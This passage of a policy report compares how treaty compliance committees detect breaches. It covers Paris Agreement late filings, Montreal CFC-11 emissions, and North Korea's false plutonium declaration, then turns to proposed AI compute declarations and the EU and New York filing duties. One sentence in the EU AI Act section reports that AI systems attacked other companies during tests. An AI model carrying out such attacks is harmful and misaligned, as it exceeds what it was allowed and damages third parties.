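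The committee has not made a finding on systemic issues. In April 2025 it recognised that 171 missing NDCs might indicate a systemic issue, and it discussed the subject again at each of its next four meetings. Some members thought the parties should set an explicit deadline for the next round of NDCs. Others wanted criteria for deciding what counts as systemic. In July 2026 the committee agreed to continue this work between meetings, which could include starting on those criteria. Its recommendations to the parties in the 2025 annual report concerned its own activities, the NDC registry, two vacant seats and its budget, not the causes of late filing.

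### The September meeting and the Antalya conference

The committee met again from 1 to 4 September 2026. Its agenda included the silent parties and its annual report (UNFCCC, 2026). At that meeting, it decided to name countries that consistently failed to make contact. *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, a UA.News piece relaying an article by Climate Home News, reports that the 2026 annual report names the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea. According to that account, they were the only parties that had submitted neither an NDC nor a BTR and had answered none of the committee's messages.

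The committee named the countries in a note to the report, describing the step as a way to encourage engagement. It invited all three to a meeting in early 2027 to discuss their difficulties. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Senegal, only the NDC is overdue, since both are least developed countries and may send a BTR when they choose. North Korea does not have that discretion. The Montreal committee had also had trouble getting answers from North Korea before the parties suspended its trade in HCFCs.

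The parties to the Paris Agreement met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. A draft of the conference's main political statement, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), commended the 167 parties that had communicated new nationally determined contributions (NDCs) by 18 November and urged the rest to follow. If the Agreement still had 194 parties, 27 had not yet done so. The draft also put the number of first biennial transparency reports (BTRs) at 140.

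The parties never adopted that text. They could not agree whether to mention a transition away from fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The appeal to countries without NDCs therefore has no official standing, although this does not affect the filing figures.

The parties also failed to agree on guidance about what NDCs should contain. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that this item moves automatically to the next conference. The committee's own work was item 17 on the UNFCCC agenda. Chatterjee and Kung do not list it among the main decisions adopted or blocked, so it is unclear whether the parties gave the committee any new instructions.

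### Help without penalties

The committee describes its role as non-adversarial and non-punitive, and the reasons governments gave for missing deadlines lend some support to that approach. A penalty would not create an inventory system in a country that lacks the data, or speed up an office that has lost its staff. In July 2026 the committee finalised a guide to the money and advice available for preparing NDCs and BTRs, which addresses these problems more directly than a penalty would.

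Penalties could also drive countries away or make them cautious about what they promise. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before the enforcement branch could rule on its target. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target, so a government that expected punishment for a late or weak plan might choose a lower one. This argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe what governments would have pledged under stricter rules.

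The main criticism is that governments can ignore the committee with almost no consequences. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* described the 45 parties without new NDCs as still breaching the Agreement's rules. After opening the first of these cases, the committee took 17 months to decide on naming any party. Unlike Kyoto's enforcement branch, it cannot suspend a country's access to carbon trading.

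Lack of capacity does not explain all the delays either. According to Carbon Brief, EU officials said their legislative process made the February 2025 deadline "basically impossible" to meet. Unnamed Indian officials said they were in "no hurry". Technical help is unlikely to change such decisions, though public pressure might.

The committee's choice of which countries to name is also open to criticism, because it gives governments a stronger reason to respond to the committee than to submit a new NDC. According to UA.News, around 30 countries, including Argentina, Egypt and Vietnam, still had no new NDC when the 2026 report appeared. The committee named only those that had also not responded to it. A government could therefore keep its name out of the report by answering a letter, even if it sent no plan.

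Széll explained the Montreal procedure's weak supervision as something countries got in return for accepting strict duties. That explanation does not fit the Paris Agreement, which combines weak supervision with targets that countries set for themselves and need not meet. The parties will have a chance to change at least the supervision in November 2027. They have asked the committee to review its rules and propose revisions for them to adopt then.

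## Why do reporting failures dominate, and which breaches went unseen?

Reporting failures clearly dominate the Kyoto record, but they dominate the Montreal record only in some years. Under the Basel Convention and the Paris Agreement, the committees' rules make it almost certain that reporting failures will dominate. None of the four records measures how often countries broke the rules, because a committee sees only the failures that someone reports or detects. For example, air samples revealed a large breach of the Montreal Protocol, the production of CFC-11 in eastern China after 2012, while the reported data showed nothing wrong.

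### The four records compared

The table uses the best available count for each committee. These counts are in different units, so they show the balance within each committee's record but can't be used to compare caseload sizes.

| Committee and period | What the record shows | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1990–1994 | 64% of the lines on particular countries concerned data | Yes, while few limits applied |
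| Montreal, 1995 | 21% of the lines on particular countries concerned data | No |
| Montreal, 2015–2024 | 20 findings over missing annual data; five parties found over a limit | Yes |
| Montreal, 2025 | Six parties with reporting failures, seven with problems over limits | No |
| Montreal, July 2026 | Seven parties with missing reports, six with problems over limits | Barely |
| Kyoto, enforcement branch | Eight of twelve cases were reporting failures; one concerned a target | Yes |
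| Basel | The secretariat, limited to reports and national contacts, brought at least 13 of 18 countries' cases | Largely by design |
| Paris, cases opened in April 2025 | 37 cases over missing reports, 171 over missing climate plans | The committee cannot hear cases about missed targets |

The row for 2015–2024 comes from an analysis by the Montreal secretariat, which UNEP published in 2025. For the reporting years 2015 to 2023, parties missed the September deadline for annual data 199 times, about 11 per cent of the reports due. In 179 of those cases, the data arrived before the annual Meeting of the Parties took its decision. In the other 20, the meeting declared the party in non-compliance. Over roughly the same period, it found only five parties in breach of a limit on production or consumption.

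Late reports therefore outnumbered parties over a limit by about forty to one, but formal findings of reporting failures outnumbered findings of exceeded limits by only four to one. The period also favours the claim, because most developing countries' first limits on HFCs applied in 2024 and the analysis ended before the committee could assess them. Problems with limits became more common as soon as it did. The counts omit the years between 1996 and 2014, when developing countries had to phase out CFCs, so they cannot show whether the claim holds for those years.

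### Five explanations

A committee can see that a report is missing without investigating. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, 158 of the 163 parties to the Kigali Amendment had told the secretariat by July 2025 that they had a licensing system for HFCs. The committee pursued the few that were overdue but did not examine what the systems contained. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that wants stricter enforcement, cites a secretariat review of 100 licensing systems (EIA, 2025). Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, although the Protocol requires every party to license them. Some of the other 30 may control exports in another way, but these possible breaches outnumber the missing notifications and did not become cases.

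The Kyoto cases also support the explanation that the kind of check determined the kind of case. Kyoto's expert teams examined the offices and methods behind each inventory, and most of the resulting cases concerned defects in those arrangements. Similarly, in a chapter on trade under the Montreal Protocol, Brack described late and missing data as a well-documented problem, while evidence of smuggling in the European Union was harder to find.

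The triggers also favour matters that a secretariat can check from its desk. The clearest example is the Basel Convention, whose secretariat cannot refer a country for an illegal shipment. But having a trigger does not guarantee cases, and the Basel committee had none in its early years. The Montreal triggers are much wider, since any party can submit a case about another party's breach, and governments can report their own difficulties before they exceed a limit. In recent years the Montreal committee has decided to discuss such warnings only if a breach follows. UNEP's analysis criticised this practice as reactive, and the practice may discourage other governments from coming forward.

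Lack of staff and data explains many individual failures. About 25 developing countries a year send the Montreal secretariat a form that is meant for the Multilateral Fund and omits some of the required data. Ten of the twelve requests to change HFC baselines that the committee considered up to 2024 failed at first, mainly because governments could not document imports. But France, Germany and Italy also reported late under Kyoto, and they did not lack trained officials. Lack of capacity also cannot easily explain sharp changes over time. The share of parties that missed the Montreal deadline rose from 3.6 per cent for 2017 data to 17.7 per cent for 2023 data. New duties to report HFCs may explain part of the rise.

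Weak capacity can explain why reports are late but not why overruns are rare, because a government that cannot count its imports will probably also struggle to control them.

Perhaps there were few cases about limits because most parties met them. Late reports offer a small test of this, because they can show whether the missing data hid an overrun. Eight parties had still not reported their 2023 data when the parties to the Montreal Protocol declared them in non-compliance in 2024. Seven had sent the data by July 2025. Six of those (Azerbaijan, Djibouti, Guinea, Iceland, Mali and San Marino) were within their limits, and the seventh, North Korea, had exceeded the targets in its plan. The governments supplied the data themselves, so the test could reveal only overruns that they were willing to report.

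Air measurements provide better evidence because they do not depend on what parties report about their own production. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, noted that concentrations of two other major CFCs, CFC-12 and CFC-113, had been falling at rates consistent with the end of production. These declines support the view that compliance with the CFC phase-out was generally good, though a global average can't show that every country complied.

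Committees may also avoid politically difficult cases. Victor found the Montreal secretariat highly reluctant to use its power to start a formal case. But reporting cases can be politically difficult too. Kyoto's facilitative branch could not agree on whether to proceed against thirteen industrialised countries that were late with a report. There are also clear counterexamples. Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended at least five countries from carbon trading, and the Montreal parties suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea. None of those countries was a major power, so these cases do not show how a committee would treat one.

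The visibility of missing reports and the design of the triggers best explain the mix of cases, because they account for the kinds of cases that are absent as well as those that are present. Good compliance probably also contributed under the Montreal Protocol. There is too little evidence to say how much political caution contributed, since cases that nobody brings leave few documents.

Better evidence could separate the five explanations:

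| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Missing reports are easy to see | Audits of randomly chosen parties, including those whose reports arrived on time and raised no questions |
| Triggers favour secretariat checks | Caseloads before and after a change in who can start a case, with no change in the underlying duties |
| Parties lack staff and data | Reporting rates in similar countries that received funding at different times |
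| Most parties met their limits | Estimates of production or consumption that do not rely on governments' reports |
| Committees avoid costly cases | Files on matters that were never referred, to see whether powerful governments received gentler treatment on similar evidence |

Random audits would be the most useful of these because they would give a rate of undetected breaches to compare with the rate in the caseload. None of the four treaties has such a programme. The Kyoto reviews covered every industrialised country's inventory and came closest, but the reviewers chose which problems to refer.

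### Incapacity or shallow treaties?

The caseloads also bear on an older dispute about why countries comply with treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep their promises. Governments enter treaties by consent and negotiate terms that suit their interests, and following an agreed rule saves them from working out a new policy each time. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to ambiguous rules, limited capacity, and the time a country's economy and institutions take to change after it joins a treaty. They thought sanctions were costly and rarely effective, and favoured a "managerial" approach based on open information, technical help and persuasion.

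The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They did not dispute that compliance was high, but argued that governments choose which treaties to write, so a high rate may show only that they agreed to things they would have done anyway. They defined the "depth" of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a country would have done without it. Countries gain little by cheating on a shallow treaty, so compliance can be high without enforcement.

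An inequality captures their reasoning. Suppose a government gains *b* by breaking a rule, other countries detect the breach with probability *p*, and the government loses *c* if caught. A government that cares only about these gains and losses will comply if *p* × *c* is at least *b*. A deeper treaty raises *b* because compliance requires the government to give up more. As treaties deepen, *p* × *c* will eventually fall below *b* unless detection improves or the penalty grows. On this argument, help and persuasion may be enough for a shallow treaty but will not sustain a deep one.

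Both sides can find support in the committees' work. Ambiguity is common in the Montreal record:

- Blank cells are one example. More than 70 parties left them in 2012, the year in which the parties asked everyone to enter a zero. For 2017 data the number was 20. UNEP links the improvement to an online form, but the form dates from 2019, when most of the fall had already happened, so the clearer instruction probably deserves much of the credit.
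- The Protocol requires countries to "establish and implement" a licensing system but to report on its "establishment and operation". The committee has had to consider whether these are the same thing.
- Libya had committed itself to a ban on buying air-conditioning equipment that used HCFCs. Its law allowed a ban only on purchases by public bodies, and in 2025 committee members disagreed about whether that fulfilled the commitment.

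Other evidence supports Downs and his co-authors. Victor concluded that the Montreal committee's direct influence was evident only where countries could comply relatively easily. Mauritania sent its missing data within days of a threat to its funding, which suggests that incapacity was not the only obstacle. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was heading for a costly failure to comply.

Both theories predict that a committee will see many late reports and few exceeded limits, so the predominance of reporting failures does not settle the dispute. If the Chayeses are right, governments that mean to comply will still fall behind on paperwork when they lack staff or clear instructions. Governments will also neglect reports if the critics are right, because lateness has no consequences, but they will stay within limits they can meet easily.

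The record can show what prompts a government to send a missing report, such as money or a threat to its funding. It cannot show how deep a treaty is, because that requires estimating what countries would have done without the treaty. Committees are almost certain to detect a missing report, but nobody knows what share of false reports they have missed, so the record cannot be used to estimate *p* for false reports, the cases that matter most.

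The Paris Agreement is also a problem for a simple version of the argument about depth, because it shows that low compliance does not necessarily mean a treaty is demanding. Countries choose the contents of their own climate plans, so submitting one should be fairly easy, but 91 per cent of parties missed the February 2025 deadline. Governments may see little reason to be punctual.

### CFC-11: the breach in the air

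CFC-11 was mainly used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. The Protocol required all countries to end production by 2010, apart from exempted uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The gas was still escaping from the "bank" of CFCs held in old foam and equipment. As the bank emptied, emissions should have fallen and atmospheric concentrations declined faster.

Instead, the decline slowed. Montzka and colleagues analysed measurements from remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The global concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Meanwhile, the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north.

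The researchers estimated emissions from measured concentrations using a model that divides the atmosphere into a few well-mixed boxes. The amount of gas in the air changes each year by the amount emitted minus the amount destroyed. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 57.5 years, so natural processes destroy roughly 1.7 per cent of it annually. The model uses that loss to calculate how much new gas must have entered the air to produce the measured trend. It gave average emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

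Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline. Montzka and colleagues tested this with more detailed three-dimensional models and found that the true increase might be as much as 50 per cent smaller. But circulation could not explain the whole change, because when they held emissions constant in the models, concentrations fell too quickly after 2012 and the gap between the hemispheres did not grow.

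They also considered whether the gas came from old foam, but that would have required the share of stored gas escaping each year to double over 15 years, which they thought improbable. If demolished buildings were the source, emissions should have risen first in developed countries, where builders had used most of the foam in the 1970s, but emissions in the United States had fallen. Accidental production in chemical plants would probably have been small. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported to the secretariat. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who did not take part in the study, called it "rogue production", according to Associated Press (2018).

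Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii gave a first indication of where the gas came from. In autumn the site receives polluted air from Asia. After 2012, but not before, CFC-11 levels there rose and fell with those of other industrial gases emitted in large quantities in eastern Asia. The researchers traced the air masses back to the same region, but the station was too far away for them to identify a country.

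Monitoring stations closer to the source narrowed the search. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) compared the timing of pollution peaks at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of the wind to work out which areas had emitted the gas. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They found no significant increase in the other areas they could observe, but much of the world was outside the network's range, so the rest of the global increase had no confirmed source.

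In 2018 field investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) traced some of the CFC-11 to Chinese foam manufacturers, among whom illegal use of the gas was widespread. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018) reported that China had responded with a nationwide enforcement campaign and closed at least one factory making the gas illegally.

In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), Montzka and other researchers estimated that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000, close to the level before the increase. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level by 2019. The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement worked, although the measurements cannot separate their effects. Some of the illegally made gas will remain in foam for decades. EIA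 (2021) noted that the exact scale of the unexpected emissions and the size of the bank of stored gas were still unknown.

### What the reports and the committee showed meanwhile

CFC-11 emissions had been rising for about five years when Montzka and colleagues published their findings. The reported figures gave the Montreal committee nothing to act on, because a declared figure near zero passes the secretariat's check against the limits. According to EIA, the committee considers illegal production only where a party's own reported production exceeds a limit. It is not known to have opened a case against China over CFC-11, before or after the findings.

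The CFC-11 increase that the committee missed was far larger than its ordinary cases. CFC-11 has an ozone-damage weight of one, so even if the true increase was half the original estimate, it came to about 6,500 weighted tonnes a year. Israel's overrun in 2024 was 2.73 weighted tonnes, and the North Korean overruns of 2021, which the committee repeatedly queried, were 0.03 weighted tonnes or less. The comparison is rough because the CFC-11 figure measures emissions and the others measure consumption.

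The parties dealt with CFC-11 largely outside the compliance procedure, by discussing it at their general meetings and seeking advice from scientific and technical panels. In 2019 the secretariat gave the committee a paper on gaps in the procedure, including its treatment of illegal production. According to UNEP, a workshop in July 2023 covered illegal production and the limits of tools for detecting unexpected emissions, and about 300 people attended an informal meeting on licensing, illegal trade and reporting in November 2025. The parties have decided to share information on illegal trade and to find sites for new monitoring stations, but by October 2025 they had not reviewed the non-compliance procedure itself.

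There could still be another hidden source. The Protocol allows countries to make CFCs as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. EIA calculated that countries produced 222,190 tonnes of the original group of CFCs in 2023, 99.7 per cent of it as feedstock. Most of that is presumably legitimate, but a government or inspector has to distinguish diverted gas from a large lawful supply.

The CFC-11 case does not settle the dispute between the Chayeses and their critics either. Foam makers had a commercial reason to cheat and little reason to expect to be caught, as Downs and his co-authors would predict. But the known offenders were companies, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese government approved the production. A state that intends to comply can still lack the means to police thousands of small factories. The later decline without a formal penalty also fits the Chayeses'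 managerial approach, unless China acted because it feared a penalty.

### Illegal trade

Smuggling can also make a national report inaccurate. A country's reported consumption depends on its licensed imports, so a cylinder that enters under a false label is missing from the total. Estimates of the scale are rough. EIA cites a 2006 estimate that put illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals at 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade. A 2022 industry estimate put illegal HFCs at up to 30 per cent of the European market. Legitimate producers lose sales to smugglers, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is large. A somewhat more independent survey of car repair shops, done by the German state of Hesse in 2019, found that about a quarter of one common refrigerant was illegal.

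Very little illegal trade comes before the Montreal committee. Governments had sent the secretariat 1,107 reports of illegal trade by the time of a recent UNEP note, but reporting is voluntary and the reports go into a database. UNEP wrote in its analysis for the committee that illegal trade "is not a compliance issue", because the traders are breaking national law. The exception is trade with countries outside the treaty.

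Comparing exporters' and importers' figures could reveal some smuggling. However, each year from 2019 to 2023, importing countries did not report the source of 17.9 to 37.5 per cent of their imports by weight. A mismatch also doesn't prove smuggling, because the two countries will record a shipment in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January.

Hazardous waste shows a similar gap between known incidents and committee cases. In August 2006, contractors dumped toxic waste from the tanker *Probo Koala* around Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire. Tens of thousands of people sought medical care, and the Ivorian authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste. The Basel committee had already existed for several years, but two years after the dumping it had still received no submissions about any country. There was some legal doubt about whether the Convention covered this waste,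 since it excludes certain wastes from ships. Under the committee's rules, only a government directly involved could have brought the matter to it.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can test a declaration against physical evidence. North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in April 1992 and required the country to declare all its nuclear material. In its initial report, filed that May, North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

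IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear complex at Yongbyon and sampled the plutonium, the waste and the equipment used to process them. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so inspectors can use the ratio of americium to plutonium to calculate how long ago a sample was separated. The results pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, not one. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same operation.

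Satellite photographs from the United States showed two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. North Korea had not declared either as a waste site. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

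The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had. Determining the amount would have required access to the waste sites and the reactor's operating records. Detection did not make North Korea comply, but it gave other governments an early warning.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if its contents are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the rules require. In North Korea's declaration, the account of the plutonium was incorrect and the list of sites was apparently incomplete.

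The environmental cases show that the same omission can affect completeness or correctness, depending on what countries must report. If a country had to list every factory that made CFC-11, leaving one out would make the list incomplete, even if every entry was accurate. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report a national total, so the same omission makes the total incorrect. When countries report only totals, it is harder to tell whether someone has miscounted a known source or left one out.

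| Case | What the government declared | Problem | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, HFCs in 2024 | Consumption above its limit | Incorrect: some refrigerants counted twice | The government's review of import records |
| CFC-11 after 2012 | Production close to zero worldwide | Incorrect totals, because they omitted illegal production | Air samples |
| North Korea, plutonium | One separation, about 90 grams | Incorrect | Analysis of inspectors' samples |
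| North Korea, waste sites | A list without two suspected sites | Apparently incomplete | Satellite photographs |

In some of the committees' work, a report can count as "complete" even if it omits information or its figures are unverified. A report can get the Basel secretariat's full score for completeness while omitting most of the country's waste. Replacing a blank cell with a zero completes the form without showing that the zero is correct.

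A current dispute over HFC-23 shows how hard it can be to check a report of zero emissions. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable. For 2024, Argentina, China, India and Mexico reported generating the gas, but only China reported releasing any, 937.8 tonnes. In a briefing to the Multilateral Fund's governing committee, EIA (2025) questioned the other three countries' reports because recent studies had found appreciable emissions even from plants with the best available controls. Those studies make a true zero unlikely, but they did not measure what these factories released, so EIA asked for the methods used to produce the figures.

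Correctness is usually easier to check because an inspector knows from the declaration where to look. The inspector can weigh the declared material, read a meter or compare an entry with an invoice. To check completeness, the inspector must search for things the declaration does not mention, and a search that finds nothing may have missed them. The IAEA relied mainly on checking declared material until undeclared activities in Iraq and the dispute with North Korea exposed the weakness of that approach. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must give inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where they have declared no nuclear material.

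## What would AI declarations contain, and how could they fail?

Proposals for AI agreements use the nuclear inspectors' distinction between correct and complete declarations. States or developers would declare their large computing clusters and the models they train on them, and inspectors would check the declarations. No such agreement exists yet. The European Union requires a simpler notice from AI developers, and New York will require one from January 2027. Figures on how many developers file are not readily available.

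Most of these rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as a multiplication. Some thresholds are as high as 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

### Declaring hardware and declaring its use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of declaration. Organisations would declare the large AI clusters they own, possibly in a register of individual chips, and what they use large clusters for. The study proposes checking these declarations with six "layers" of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes.

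Declarations of use would reveal much more than declarations of ownership, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, training data and records of the model's use. Companies guard this information closely, so Baker and colleagues want inspectors to test it inside secure hardware that releases little more than the result. Baker and colleagues consider ownership less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

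Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. States must report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve them in writing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has the same thresholds.

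| | MIRI draft | "Six layers" study |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The state, including for companies in its jurisdiction | Organisations that own or use large clusters |
| Smallest cluster covered | More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Thousands of high-end chips |
| Smallest training run covered | Above 10^22 FLOP | Thousands of chips for several months |
| Hardware details | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and connections | Facts about ownership of large clusters |
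| Details of use | Code, data and estimated FLOP for each run | Weights, data, code, intermediate results and hardware utilisation |
| First deadline | Chip register within 120 days; each run before it starts | None set |
| Updates | Register every 90 days; 14 days' notice before moving chips | At intervals to be chosen |

Under the MIRI draft, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together on a task. Three servers in one building, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, would therefore need to be on the register. Broken chips stay on the register until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, so a state can't remove chips by reporting that they no longer work.

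The two proposals would produce very different numbers of declarations. A run on 2,000 H100s for two months, at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would use about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is near the bottom of the range that concerns Baker and colleagues, but about 400 times MIRI's reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so MIRI's register would probably include many universities and ordinary companies. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because that many could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

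*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares these two proposals with six others. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, six include tracking of newly made chips, and five include reports on how organisations use compute. The four that set thresholds would ban training above different levels, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under the MIRI draft but too small to need a licence under two of the other proposals.

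Some proposals ask for declarations about the purpose or method of a run as well as its size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring developers to submit training on monitored clusters, including all the code, to inspectors. Inspectors would look for new methods that might have come from banned research, because a secret team could develop a method on a few hidden chips and then need a large declared cluster to apply it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a lighter check, in which customers declare how they intend to use the chips and auditors compare that with the customer's line of business. Auditors might then question a biology laboratory with unusually high compute use.

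### Filing duties already in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model has met the condition, and the developer can use it to argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has reported, it can designate the model as a systemic risk without a notice.

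The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. During that year, the Commission says, its AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice, much as the Montreal secretariat starts with a letter. It did not say how many notifications it had received. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52 Procedure*), but it is unclear whether an official list is available.

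In late August 2026 the Commission sent binding requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The requests followed incidents in which AI systems had attacked other companies during tests, and also covered possible copyright breaches. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) described such requests as a possible first step towards a formal investigation.

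By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. Press accounts describe questions about safety and copyright, not overdue compute notices, so the requests are weak evidence about how well developers file notices. Companies that fail to take adequate safety measures can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

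The United States earlier tried a similar reporting duty. A presidential order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a second duty, for cloud companies that hosted very large clusters. A cluster had to be reported if it exceeded both 10^20 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. The smallest reportable cluster was therefore over 6,000 times as powerful as the smallest one reportable under the MIRI draft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no count of the reports filed under it is readily available.

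New York will register developers rather than training runs. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. The statement is more like the Basel Convention's list of national contacts than a declaration of compute.

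New York has no filings to assess yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the law prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, according to the National Law Review. That wording would cover deliberate errors of correctness and completeness, but not honest mistakes.

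The existing duties depend heavily on companies' self-reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to check whether reported compute was accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. The Montreal committee was in a similar position in its early years.

### A run near the limit

In an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) explains how to estimate training compute. A developer can work from the model's design or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

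*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the total compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds and *H* each chip's maximum speed. *U* is utilisation, the fraction of that maximum speed the chips achieve on average. Chips never reach their maximum for a whole run because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip has a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, slightly more than an H100. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so at full speed the run would use about 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP. The actual total depends on utilisation:

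| Utilisation | Total compute | Compared with a limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.3 × 10^25 | 7% below |
| 32.2% | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the limit |
| 40% | 1.24 × 10^26 | 24% above |

Two engineers could honestly report chip utilisation of 30 and 40 per cent for the same training run. In each training step, a forward pass runs data through the model, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, calculates how to adjust the weights. To save memory, the software may discard results from the forward pass and calculate them again later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about four operations for every three that the training requires. One engineer might count only the required operations and get 30 per cent, while the other counts every operation and gets 40. A treaty would therefore need to specify whether repeated operations count.

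Idle time can cause the same discrepancy. If the cluster achieves 40 per cent utilisation while running but is idle for a quarter of the 90 days, its average over the period is 30 per cent. Using 40 per cent for the full 90 days would wrongly put the run over the limit.

Number format also matters, because chips can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers. The MIRI draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't halve its total by treating two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation.

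The EU guidelines accept estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. With that margin, if a developer declares a total between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26, the true total could be on either side of a 10^26 limit. The run in the example is far above the EU's own threshold of 10^25, but a run one-tenth the size would raise the same problem there. The guidelines also aren't legally binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

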